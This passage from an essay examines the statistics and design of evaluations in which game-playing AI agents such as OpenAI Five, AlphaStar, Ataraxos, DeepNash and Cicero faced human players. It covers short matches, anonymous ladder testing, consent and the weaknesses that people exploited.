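N0tail, an OG player, made this argument in an interview after the match. Irpan quotes him as saying that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, would win more out of ten, and would start winning "very very reliably" over 50. N0tail thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see.

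His first claim is compatible with the record. If OpenAI Five's true win rate were 78%, the lowest rate consistent with its 12 straight wins, a team would win at least one game out of five about 71% of the time. The claim about 50 games is harder to assess because no professional team played OpenAI Five that many times in a scheduled match.

The length of a match could change the conclusion about who is better. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of winning its first game against a professional, and that chance falls by 3 percentage points with each game as the professional learns. The agent would win a two-game match 2–0 about 78% of the time. Over a longer match, it would win 76.5% of the first ten games on average, but only 46.5% of the next ten.

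Team Secret lost its first game against OpenAI Five quickly and then won two, which fits the pattern of professionals learning to beat a system as they play it. But two evenly matched teams would produce that sequence one time in eight. SG Esports lost four games in a row, so it apparently did not learn to beat OpenAI Five within one session. MaNa also lost his first five games against AlphaStar, although he faced a new agent each time.

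#### Private matches before public ones

Private matches can add to the laboratory's advantage because it learns how its agent does against professionals, while the next opponents may learn nothing about the agent. OpenAI announced at its match against OG that it had won three private series. OG could study the agent's public games from August 2018, but that version played in a different style and lost to the final one 99.9% of the time.

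Private matches also let a laboratory choose which results to publish. An agent that wins half its games has a 25% chance of winning a two-game match 2–0. If a laboratory arranges four such matches in private, it has a 68% chance of at least one 2–0 win, and it could publish only that one. Scheduling a public match only after good private results causes a milder version of the same problem, because good results usually include some luck and the next ones tend to be a little worse.

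OpenAI largely avoided selective reporting by publishing both its private wins and its private losses to Team Secret. Berner and colleagues describe their list of professional teams as complete. According to Irpan, OpenAI announced at the OG event that it had won each of the three private series 2–0, but the published list includes three, four and three games. The extra games were probably played after each series had been decided, and OpenAI Five won them all.

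In DeepMind's January broadcast, every game AlphaStar won was a recording, and it lost the only live game, as Rock Paper Shotgun noted. After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI pointed out that both systems had beaten good professionals in private but lost their earlier live matches.

A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by announcing the opponent, number of games, rules and agent version before the first game, and by publishing every result. It can also let the opponents practise against the agent, which would make the match a harder test and reduce the effect of unfamiliarity.

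### A longer match: Stratego in 2025

Stratego is a board game in which two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and learn the identity of an opponent's piece only when it fights. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the DeepNash system reached third place among human players on an online platform after 50 ranked games in April 2022. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos, which they call the first superhuman Stratego player. Ataraxos learned through self-play and searches ahead before each move.

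Their main test was a match against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Its design differed greatly from the StarCraft and Dota matches:

| | OpenAI Five against OG | AlphaStar against MaNa | Ataraxos against Niemeijer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 2 | 5, then 1 live | 20 |
| Time | One day | One day, then a live game five weeks later | Three weeks |
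| Agents | One | A different one in each game | One |
| Result | 2–0 | 5–0, then 0–1 | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |

Sokota and colleagues chose 20 games partly because Stratego involves a lot of chance. Strong players have to vary their play unpredictably, so weaker players beat them more often than in chess. They also wanted Niemeijer to have time to find and exploit weaknesses in Ataraxos. They told him that it would not adapt to him, and they spread the games out so that he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, totaling $1,300.

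Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%. Sokota and colleagues report a p-value of less than 0.00026, which is the probability that an equally strong player would do at least this well by chance. The figure matches a calculation that leaves out the draws and uses only the other 16 games, of which Ataraxos won 15. If the players were equal, all 65,536 possible sequences of wins and losses would be equally likely. Seventeen of them contain at least 15 wins, so the probability is 17/65,536, or 0.00026. Under the same assumptions, the result rules out a win rate below about 74% in games that don't end in a draw. Ten straight wins would give the same limit.

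Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions don't hold, because Niemeijer could change his strategy from game to game. The overall score could hide a late improvement by him, so the order of the results matters when judging whether he was learning to beat Ataraxos. Even if all five games that Ataraxos failed to win had been in the second half of the match, it would have scored 70% over those ten games. But if they had been the last five games, Niemeijer would have scored 60% over them.

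Ataraxos's Stratego match against Niemeijer is much stronger evidence of superhuman play than OpenAI Five's two games against OG. Niemeijer played the same agent throughout and had time to study it, but won only once. Stratego is turn-based, so differences in clicking speed or camera control could not explain the result. Ataraxos took about 1.26 seconds per move on average, under a clock that gave each player a 15-minute reserve and three free seconds per move.

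Even 20 games against one person don't show whether players with other styles would do better. Sokota and colleagues partly addressed this by letting anyone at the 2025 Stratego World Championship play Ataraxos. It won 38 of 40 games, which rules out win rates below about 85% if the games were independent. Sokota and colleagues describe the games as a demonstration, and the opponents were probably weaker than Niemeijer on average, so the result mainly shows that Ataraxos could handle a range of styles.

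A separate agent played Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, in four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. It won all four series, with a combined p-value below 0.000013. If no game ended in a draw, a p-value that small requires about 130 wins out of 200. That is a smaller margin than in the match against Niemeijer, and a match of two or even ten games might easily not have shown it.

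## Anonymous play on online ladders

On an online ladder, an agent can play many people who play as they usually do, as long as nobody recognises it, whereas professionals in a scheduled match know they are facing a program and can prepare for it. In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European Battle.net ladder under anonymous accounts. The claim that it outranked 99.8% of players comes from those games.

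### The 2019 test on Battle.net

Blizzard announced the test in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, which explained that players could opt in to possibly facing AlphaStar and change their choice at any time. They would not learn which opponent was AlphaStar, or when and how often it would play. The games otherwise followed the ladder's normal rules, so Battle.net chose the opponents and the results changed players' ratings as usual. AlphaStar did not learn from the games. It met only players who had opted in, which most did, according to Vinyals and colleagues.

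DeepMind tested each race's agent at three points in its training:

| Version | Games per race | Rating | Position among ranked European players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human games only | 30 | Terran 3,947, Protoss 3,607, Zerg 3,544 (average 3,699) | Above 84% |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | Still rising when the test stopped | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | Above 99.8% |

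The ranked players were the roughly 90,000 people active enough to be placed in a league on the European server. At most about 180 of them can have been rated higher than the final AlphaStar. The comparison doesn't include South Korea, whose players *Where's AlphaStar?* (Gong, 2019) describes as dominant, though by a shrinking margin.

The imitation-only agents learned from players rated above 3,500, and DeepMind then tuned them on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. They averaged only 3,699 on the human ladder. League training added about 2,350 points, enough that the imitation-only agents would almost never win a game against the final ones.

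AlphaStar played on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed the ladder's pool of seven maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used the four that remained from the old pool instead of retraining. The rules allowed this, since human players also have to select only four maps. But human players had to learn any new map they wanted to play, while AlphaStar never played on one. Its rating is therefore evidence of skill on maps it had trained on, and doesn't show how quickly its play would have worsened when the pool changed again.

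### From wins to a rating

Battle.net's rating, which players call MMR (matchmaking rating), works much like TrueSkill. Let r be the agent's rating and rᵢ the rating of an opponent. Each rating has an uncertainty, u or uᵢ, between 0.1 and 1. The chance that the agent wins is

P = Φ( (r − rᵢ) / (400 · √(2 + u² + uᵢ²)) ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. DeepMind set both uncertainties to 0.1, which makes the divisor about 568. An agent with a lead of 200 points then wins with probability Φ(200/568) = Φ(0.352), or about 64%. If both uncertainties were 1, the divisor would be 800 and the same lead would give only a 60% chance.

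To rate the final agents, DeepMind chose the rating r that made their actual results most probable. If an agent won 20 of 30 games against opponents all rated 5,800, its rating would be 6,045, because the formula gives a 66.7% chance of winning to a player rated 245 points above an opponent. One win fewer or more would change the rating by about 50 points, to about 5,994 or 6,098.

According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar's final agents won 61 of their 90 games, or about 20 per race. Each agent's rating is based on 30 games, which gives it a standard error of about 130 points from chance alone. The Protoss agent was probably better than the Zerg agent, since 440 points separate them, but the Terran agent's rating is too close to the other two to rank it confidently. The average of the three ratings, 6,053, is much more precise,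 with a standard error of about 75 points.

Setting the uncertainties to their minimum probably made the ratings slightly low. The agents won more than half their games, so their ratings were above their opponents', and larger uncertainties would have widened the gap by increasing the divisor. In the example, a divisor of 800 gives a rating of 6,145 instead of 6,045.

The method cannot estimate r for an agent that never loses, because a higher r always makes a perfect record more probable. This happened in one match-up, where the Protoss agent won all its games against Terran players.

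DeepMind checked its calculation on the 200 most recent games of TLO, a professional who had lost to AlphaStar in December 2018. It gave him a rating of 6,334, and Battle.net had reported an average of 6,336. The check shows that the formula reproduces Battle.net's ratings, but not that a rating from 30 games is accurate to within a few points. Even a rating from 200 games has a random error of about 50 points, and the two figures agree so closely partly because both come from the same wins and losses.

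Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, as calling the result essentially superhuman. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs, told the magazine that AlphaStar was the strongest program in any StarCraft game but nowhere near world-champion level. The ratings support Churchill's assessment, since by the formula TLO would have a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and about an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent.

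### How players found the accounts

In the midpoint test, each race's agent started from a new, unranked account. Gong reported that by 28 July 2019, players on Reddit had identified three accounts they suspected were AlphaStar. All three had "barcode" names, made of capital I's and lower-case l's that look almost the same on screen. The names were weak evidence, since many people on the ladder use barcodes. But each account had played exactly 60 games, and they had won 53, 53 and 52. Players who watched the replays saw an opponent that never used control groups and, according to Scientific American, did things that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person.

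DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed and view, but the agent still selected units directly, so any experienced player could identify it from a replay. An anonymous test needs an agent whose recorded actions look human, which is a stricter requirement than a fair limit on speed.

Vinyals and colleagues state that players identified the agents after 50 games and that DeepMind stopped the midpoint test while the rating was still rising. They report 60 games per race, which matches the accounts that players found. The agents seem to have played about ten more games each after the discovery.

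Stopping the ladder games early probably made the midpoint agents look weaker than they were. A player whose ladder rating is accurate wins about half the time, because the matchmaker finds opponents of equal strength. The three accounts had won 158 of 180 games (88%), so they were still climbing past weaker players. Some of the apparent improvement between day 27 and day 44 may therefore come from the early stop.

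For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts at once and regularly switched to new ones. This made the accounts harder to identify from their records, but it also meant that no account would play enough games to reach an accurate rating. DeepMind therefore started the accounts at ratings drawn at random from the range it had estimated for the midpoint agents, and calculated the final ratings itself from the pooled results.

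The starting ratings affected only which opponents the agents met, because DeepMind's calculation ignored where an account had begun. They made the games more informative, since thirty games from a fresh account would have included many that the agents were very likely to win. Under the rating formula, a game that an agent has a 95% chance of winning provides only about a third as much information about its rating as an even game.

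It is hard to tell how well the final test stayed blind. Medical researchers sometimes check this by asking participants in a blind trial to guess which treatment they received. Blizzard could similarly have asked everyone who opted in, after each game, whether they thought their opponent was AlphaStar. The answers after games between two people would have shown how often players wrongly suspect a machine.

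### What anonymity measures and what it hides

According to Blizzard, DeepMind wanted AlphaStar's opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. A rating formula treats the agent's chance of beating a given opponent as constant throughout the test. If opponents learned to recognise an agent, it might perform like a 6,200-rated player in the first half of its games and a 5,800-rated player in the second. A single rating fitted to all the games would be about 6,000, which describes neither half. Anonymity prevents this, which makes a rating from 30 games meaningful.

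For the same reason, the test couldn't measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and studied it, a limit that DeepMind acknowledged. Strong human players face such opponents more often. Few people play at the top of a ladder, so they often meet the same rivals and learn their habits. AlphaStar kept changing accounts, which prevented anyone from doing this.

Players disagreed about how much anonymity helped AlphaStar. In *AlphaStar paper is out*, a discussion on Blizzard's forum, one argued that a strategy's win rate shifts over time and can only be measured over a long period. Another pointed out that StarCraft II is anonymous anyway, because anyone can copy anyone's name. That is true, and human professionals can also play under barcode names. But the first player identified the test's real weakness. If many players had adopted AlphaStar's unusual strategies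 after seeing them, others would have learned to counter them, and a test of 90 games was too short for that to happen.

Opting in could also have changed the result. Players who opted in may have been more curious about AI than those who refused, and they knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar. A suspicious player might have tried something unusual to see how a program would respond, and won or lost because of it. These effects were probably small because most players opted in and AlphaStar played only a few games on a busy ladder. DeepMind could have checked by comparing the ratings and usual strategies of players who opted in with those of players who refused.

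The ladder games covered a much wider range of opponents than the December matches. The final agents met a new opponent in most games, at a level where professionals were common, and played each of the three races against all three. A weakness that many strong players exploit in their normal games would have led to losses, but one that opponents had to know to look for could easily have gone unnoticed.

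### What the replays showed

DeepMind published the replays of all the Battle.net games, so other people could look for such weaknesses. The cannon-rush losses that Huang and colleagues describe came from these replays. *Revisiting of AlphaStar* lists weak scouting, a failure to change tactics, and a lack of strategic view, reasoning and planning among AlphaStar's limitations. Churchill suspected that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had never seen.

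These findings may explain some of the 29 losses in the final test. But analysts looking for weaknesses naturally start with the lost games, and may pay less attention to games in which the same strategies failed. To measure a weakness, they would have to classify the opponent's strategy in every game and compare win rates, and even then the samples would be small. If opponents had tried one unusual attack in six of the 90 games and won five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

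Replays of AlphaStar's games can suggest a weakness, but confirming it takes more games against the agent. DeepMind released the replays after the Battle.net test had ended, so players who studied them could not try what they learned against AlphaStar on the ladder.

### Master, DeepNash and Cicero

Three other well-known systems played people on public game sites in a similar way:

| | Master (Go) | DeepNash (Stratego) | Cicero (Diplomacy) |
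|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Late December 2016 to early January 2017 | April 2022 | August to October 2022 |
| Games | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Opponents | Leading professionals | Strong players on Gravon | 82 people in an online league |
| Result | 60 wins | 42 wins, third place | More than twice the average human score |
| Disclosure | DeepMind revealed that it was AlphaGo at the end | The site's owner consented | Meta revealed it after the games |

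#### Master

Master, a new version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, won 60 straight fast games on two Asian Go servers. Its opponents included Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. By the calculation used for scheduled matches, 60 straight wins rule out a true win rate below about 95%, a much higher bound than a short match against one champion could establish. However, the games were much quicker than those in major tournaments, which probably hurt the human players more than the program. Professionals also discussed Master's games during the run, so later opponents had more warning than AlphaStar's did.

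#### DeepNash

DeepNash played on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives it a rating of 1,799 for 2022, behind two players at 1,868 and 1,831. Its 84% win rate means most of its opponents were much weaker. If Gravon's points have the same scale as Elo's, DeepNash was about 290 points stronger than its average opponent, with a margin of error of about ±130 points. With different luck, it could easily have finished first or some way below third. DeepMind excluded three matches from the rating, two played by an earlier version of the agent and one that timed out because of a human error.

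The games against people also revealed faults that hadn't appeared when DeepNash played itself. DeepMind had added rules to the trained agent, one to help it remember what opponents' moves had revealed and another to remove obvious mistakes. Neither rule significantly improved its results against a copy without them, but both seemed to prevent errors against people. Some of the evidence came from Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked with the team and tested successive versions.

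Anonymous tests can also hide an agent's faults. DeepNash originally gave a tiny probability to moves that were clear blunders. An opponent who knew this could avoid fights and make harmless moves until it blundered. If the agent had a one in 1,000 chance of blundering on each turn, it would do so at least once in 63% of games in which it made 1,000 moves. An opponent who thought that DeepNash was a person would have no reason to try this. DeepMind removed very unlikely moves before the 50 Gravon games, but a weakness that the developers hadn't found could have gone unnoticed in all 50.

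#### Cicero

Cicero, built by Meta, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private messages before they move. It entered a league of fast games on the site webDiplomacy and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, Meta reported in *Science* in 2022. According to Meta, no player indicated in messages during the games that they suspected a program, although one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts afterwards.

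Anonymity mattered more to Cicero's result than to AlphaStar's. A StarCraft player who recognises AlphaStar can choose a different strategy, but Diplomacy players who recognise a program can refuse to trust it or join forces against it. Cicero played as an apparent human, and its score might have been much lower if its opponents had known it was a program.

The small number of games is also a bigger problem in Diplomacy, where a player shares each board with six others and an ally's mistakes can decide the result. Cicero's forty games are enough to show that it did better than its league's average, but its top-10% position depends on how many games the human players completed, because someone who has played only two or three can rank high or low by luck.

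### A longer test on the Generals.io ladder

A recent case (2026) addresses the complaint that DeepMind's test was too short. Straka and colleagues kept one unchanged version of their Generals.io agent on the game's public ladder for two months. It played 1,147 rated games from two accounts and won 946 of them, or 82.5%. Its results varied with its human opponents' strength in the way that a rating model predicts:

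| Rating of human opponents | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and above | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90 to 99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

The agent led the site's standings at the end of all ten weeks, but Straka and colleagues caution that these standings reflect a single record and are not separate tests. They also recalculated the ratings with six methods, using all 173,776 ranked games played by anyone in that period, and the agent came first under each method. For each one, they estimated the chance that some other player was really at least as good.

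These chances depend heavily on how quickly the rating reacts to new results. In an Elo system, a setting called K determines how many points a rating can change after one game. With K = 10, a rating reflects roughly a player's last 40 games, and the chance that any other player matched the agent was 0.3%. With K = 40, it reflects only about ten games, so a player on a lucky run can briefly get a very high rating, and the chance rose to 25%. Straka and colleagues claim more than 95% confidence under five of the six methods. That holds when they compare the agent only with the 571 players who had at least 100 games, but among all 14,616 players, the middle setting, K = 20, gives a chance of 6% and narrowly misses that level.

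This is much stronger evidence than 30 games per race, and people had time to get used to the agent. Two of the best players played it 50 and 256 times, including a few games after the two months ended. The test also needed far less secrecy, because programs already played on the Generals.io ladder, including one openly named Human.exe. One of the agent's own accounts was named L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like a training run label. But Generals.io is a smaller game than StarCraft II, with fewer professional-level players, so the same method might find more weaknesses in an agent for a game with a larger community.

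### Did the opponents consent?

AlphaStar's opponents knew more than Master's opponents did, because Blizzard told them about the test in advance and let them refuse. They agreed to play AlphaStar without knowing which game would be against it. Blizzard also told them that DeepMind would use their replays in its research and gave an address for questions about personal data.

But the notice described the agent as more restricted than it was. It said that AlphaStar received no information about its opponent outside the camera's view and could send units only to places within that view. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar did receive the owner and position of enemy units outside the view, though not their type, and could choose targets there. The notice warned that the plans could change, and the difference probably wouldn't have changed many people's minds about playing, but players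 agreed to a somewhat fairer opponent than they got. Some may have believed that AlphaStar had no restrictions, because Gong reported that DeepMind had removed them all.

The test also did players some minor harm. They lost rating points when AlphaStar beat them, and those who met a new account early in its climb lost to an opponent much stronger than its rating suggested. Blizzard had a good reason to count the games, because players may not try as hard if they know a game doesn't count, and exempting only AlphaStar's games would have revealed which ones they were. Blizzard could have restored the lost points after the test without affecting players' effort or AlphaStar's anonymity.

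DeepMind had no such procedure for Master. One defence is that Master's opponents had chosen to play strangers with made-up names on servers where they risked only their time. Asking first would also have changed the test, since professionals might have declined or prepared specially. But agreeing to play an unknown person is different from agreeing to take part in a company's test, especially for professionals, whose losses became part of a widely publicised 60–0 record. DeepMind could have asked the servers to send out a general notice like Blizzard's, as it did for its next big online test, with AlphaStar.

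The owner of Gravon gave permission for DeepNash to play there. An owner can decide whether a program may use the site, but can't decide for each player whether to take part in research. DeepMind did restrict one behavior to avoid annoying players. In games against people, the agent tended to threaten the same piece repeatedly by moving back and forth, which sometimes led to a draw in a game it could have won. Stratego's rules allow this up to a limit, but some players could consider it unsporting.

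The objection to anonymous play is strongest for Cicero, because it had to talk to its opponents. Players told it their plans and made promises to it, believing that a person was reading their messages. Diplomacy players expect lies about moves and alliances, but they normally assume that their allies are human. On the other hand, the stakes of a game are limited, and Meta could hardly have measured how people negotiate with an apparent human if it had told them which player was the program. Telling players that some games in the league might include a program would have kept most of the benefit of anonymity, although they might then have spent part of each game trying to identify it.

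Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by telling a random half of the opponents that they are facing a program. If the agent won 68% of its games against those who didn't know and 60% against those who did, the difference would show how much it depended on surprise. With 45 games in each half, as in a test the size of AlphaStar's, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so detecting an 8-point effect would take several hundred games.

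An evaluation can also produce a clear result without a ladder when opponents know what they are playing. Sokota and colleagues arranged a Barrage Stratego series in which the opponents knew they were facing Ataraxos. Pim Niemeijer first played 50 games against a version that did not search ahead and scored 45%, counting draws as half. He then scored 33% against the version with search, even though it set up its pieces in the same way and he had already learned a good deal about it. The agent's advantage therefore did not depend on hiding what it was, at least against one very strong player.

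## Open public access and repeated play

When the public can play an agent as often as it likes, opponents know what they are facing and can try a new plan after each defeat. From 18 to 21 April 2019, a few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let teams of anyone who registered play against OpenAI Five or alongside it, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI wanted to learn to what extent people could exploit the agent or reliably beat it. It had reason to expect weaknesses, because its earlier one-against-one Dota 2 agent had beaten some of the best players in the world and then lost to visitors at a tournament who tried whatever they could think of.

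### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the results of its one-on-one Dota 2 bot against professionals over five days in August, including 10–0 against Arteezy, 6–0 against Sumail, 2–0 against Dendi and 2–1 against Pajkatt. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement of 11 August, called the bot undefeated against many top professionals, including Sumail. But according to OpenAI's timeline, Sumail had also played the previous day's version and beaten it 2–1. OpenAI changed the bot almost daily, so a player who found a weakness might never meet the same version again.

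Pajkatt won once by buying a magic wand, which restores health, much earlier than usual, then drawing the bot into a fight and healing himself. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because it trained against copies of itself, which bought from a list of a few dozen item sets that OpenAI had written. OpenAI then added the early wand to the list.

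At The International that month, OpenAI set up the bot for visitors, who played more than 1,000 games and could use any trick they liked. The successful tricks fell into three groups:

- Luring creeps, the weak computer-controlled soldiers that each side sends out in waves. A player could get the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens were following. The bot's tower eventually fell.
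- Buying two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the lead to kill the bot once more.
- Landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession at the start. This took a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it.

The first two tricks seem to need more knowledge than skill, so a crowd was probably better at finding them than a few professionals playing a handful of games each. OpenAI did not publish how many games the visitors won, so their win rate can't be compared with the Arena's. *Open AI Five*, a set of student slides (Kollortz, 2019), dates the first professional win by normal play to 7 September. If that date is right, professionals could beat the bot without tricks within about a month.

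OpenAI thought it could fix each weakness in the one-on-one bot as it had fixed the one Pajkatt found, by adding the missing situation to training. It did not expect this to work in the five-a-side game, where an agent has to cope with strange situations it has never seen. Irpan (2019), writing just after the OG match, predicted that somebody in the Arena would find a trick OpenAI Five could not handle. He argued that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

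### Counting the games

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams in the Arena and won 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. People often abandoned games they were losing, and some left right after a draft that went badly. Berner and colleagues counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins, since OpenAI Five never abandoned a game.

| What is counted | Total | Result for OpenAI Five | Share |
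|---|---|---|---|
| All games, with abandoned games as wins | 7,257 games | 7,215 won | 99.4% |
| Finished games only | 4,117 games | 4,075 won | 99.0% |
| Teams | 3,193 teams | 3,164 never beat it | 99.1% |

Although the first two percentages are close, the loss rate is about 1.8 times as high when abandoned games are left out (1.02%) as when they count as human losses (0.58%). Leaving them out assumes that people would have won 1% of them, which is too generous because people mostly quit when they were losing. Counting them all as losses is slightly unfair to the human teams, since players left a few games for technical or personal reasons. If everyone had played to the end, the win rate would probably have been between 99.0% and 99.4%.

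GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs 4,075 wins, which counts only finished games, with a 99.4% win rate that includes abandoned ones. Berner and colleagues write at one point that OpenAI Five defeated 99.4% of human players, but the figure is the percentage of games it won.

The abandoned games are a bigger problem for anyone looking for weaknesses, because they make up 43% of the total. In August 2018, OpenAI Five had lost only long games, and players who quit early never got that far. A team could also test a new idea, quit as soon as it failed, and start again. The published totals do not distinguish such an experiment from an ordinary defeat.

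### Why the average is a poor measure of exploitability

A win rate from open public play depends on who chooses to play. If beginners had played and lost another 7,257 games in the Arena, OpenAI Five's win rate would have risen to 99.7%, but its weaknesses would have been the same.

If team i has a probability wᵢ of beating the agent and plays nᵢ of the N games, the expected share of games that people win is

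Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · wᵢ.

Exploitability depends instead on the largest wᵢ, even if the team with that wᵢ plays very few games. In the Arena, one team won ten games. This was the most informative result of the event, yet excluding those games would only raise OpenAI Five's win rate from 99.42% to 99.56%.

ONE Esports and Player.One (2019) both describe the ten wins as a streak, and Player.One names the team's leader as ainodehna. By the calculation used for scheduled matches, ten straight wins rule out a true win rate below about 74%. That limit is too high because this team was picked out afterwards as the best of 3,193. If every team had played ten games with the same win rate p, the chance that at least one won all ten would be at most 3,193 · p¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 33%. Even by this cautious calculation, the team could beat the agent about a third of the time, more than 50 times the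 average rate.

The other 28 winning teams provide much less evidence. Excluding the ten-win team, they won 32 of the 42 games between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

Press reports disagree on the details. Player.One counts 22 winning teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) lists three other teams with three straight wins each, which is possible with 22 winning teams but not with 29. GamesBeat reports that 115 different players beat the agent. That is more players than 22 teams of five could have, and fewer than 29 teams would have unless some players won with more than one team. If some did, the counts by team understate how often the same people came back and won.

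GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. If that percentage covers all their games together, they played about 175 games, or six per team. The 24% figure overstates how good these teams were, because it leaves out equally good teams that were unlucky. A team with a 5% chance of winning each of six games has a 26% chance of winning at least one, and the teams that do will average a 19% win rate.

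About five in six Arena games were cooperative, with people playing alongside OpenAI Five. Teams that played against it averaged 2.3 games each, so most had little practice. The 99.4% win rate therefore mainly measures how it did against teams that had played it once or twice, much like the matches against professionals but with weaker opponents.

### How the winning teams played

According to GamesBeat, OpenAI Five won its first 458 games in the Arena and lost the next one, a little over six hours after the start. ONE Esports reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes.

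ONE Esports also gives the most detailed account of the ten-win team, though it names no source for it. The team used the same strategy, split-pushing, each time. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along one of the three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no creeps accompany the attackers, so OpenAI Five could not break through. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and run. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient, so once the ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly with items that increase damage to buildings.

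If this account is accurate, the same plan worked ten times, so the weakness was consistent. OpenAI had frozen the agent, so it could not change its response. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes teams repeating whatever had worked for them.

Players' remarks during the Arena fit this account. An OpenAI developer with the username nadipity hosted a question session on Reddit while the event was running. One player who had watched some of the human wins thought the agent reacted only to what it could see, so it did not expect a missing opponent to be attacking elsewhere. Another listed split-pushing and area-damage spells as weaknesses. A third said the agent was not told where one such spell had landed and noticed it only after taking damage. A developer agreed that the agent's data left some things out.

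Split-pushing was also an obvious strategy to try. In a Reddit thread that gwern opened on the OG match, one commenter called it the typical counter to early group attacks like OpenAI Five's, but said the heroes who make it possible were missing from the pool of 17. If so, the restricted pool protected OpenAI Five from a strategy that might have been easier to carry out with the full choice of heroes.

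This is weak evidence for anything beyond the one team, and none of these accounts describes how the other 28 teams won. Player.One adds that people won 27 of the 42 games from the Radiant side of the map and 15 from the Dire side. OpenAI Five was about 5 percentage points better as Radiant, and its developers had noticed that it behaved somewhat differently on the two sides. If people were equally likely to win from either side, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 9% of the time. Checking whether the winners shared a method would mean reviewing the replays of all 42 games and, for comparison, a sample of defeats in which teams tried the same plan.

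### What OpenAI already knew

The matches of August 2018 had already shown that avoiding early fights could work against the agent, but none of its later opponents had played it often enough to refine such a plan. Invisibility was also a known gap, since OpenAI had excluded it from the June 2018 matches. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG picked Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, as part of a line-up meant to exploit the agent's perceived weaknesses, but OG still lost.

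In August 2018, OpenAI planned to remove the last of the scripts that controlled parts of the agent's play. Some remained during the Arena, when OpenAI's Greg Brockman, quoted by ONE Esports, called them a clear weakness that training would not change. He said the agent could learn to handle invisibility. The two problems may be connected, however, because players reveal invisible heroes with items such as special wards, and nadipity explained that a script decided when the agent bought wards.

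The developers had tried to replace at least one script by letting the agent learn to move items in and out of its reserve slots. The agent did about as well as the script, but the developers lost the learned version when they had to return to an earlier checkpoint because training had become unstable.

Such gaps could last because the agent trained through self-play. One developer told players that the agent had learned to counter the strategies it developed during training. Another said that because the agent only played itself, it greatly underestimated how well a five-hero attack would work against people. If its copies rarely split-pushed well, it had little reason to learn a defence.

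In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub (2019), Brockman answered critics who had concluded that OpenAI Five could not adapt. He said that after its losses in 2018, people had concluded it could not do strategy, and OpenAI had trained it for longer. He hinted at the same remedy this time. Longer training could well have made the agent harder to beat, but it would still have been frozen, so an opponent who found a weakness could keep exploiting it. Packt Hub wrongly claims that the agent kept learning during the Arena. The developers had exported the model a few days earlier and did not train it on any of the games.

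Brockman also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that people find in hand-written game bots. The results support this, since only a few teams won more than once and the winning players had an average solo rating of about 6,500, far above the typical player's. But four days is a short time to look for a weakness, and the ten-win team found one it could use reliably.

### Twelve hours against one pair of agents

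DeepMind had run a narrower and more intensive test on its agents for Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents had trained in a population, with and against one another. In *Science* in 2019, DeepMind reported that they had done better than strong human players in a tournament. DeepMind also had two professional game testers, who could talk to each other freely, play a fixed pair of agents repeatedly. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of the games, drew 6.3% and lost about 69%.

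The Arena had thousands of teams that mostly played two or three games each, whereas this test had one team that played for 12 hours. The average Arena player spent about two and a half hours playing, according to GamesBeat. An intensive test is better at finding weaknesses that take practice to exploit, while a wide one is better at finding tricks that only an unusual player would think of. Two testers are a small sample, even if finding faults in games is their job.

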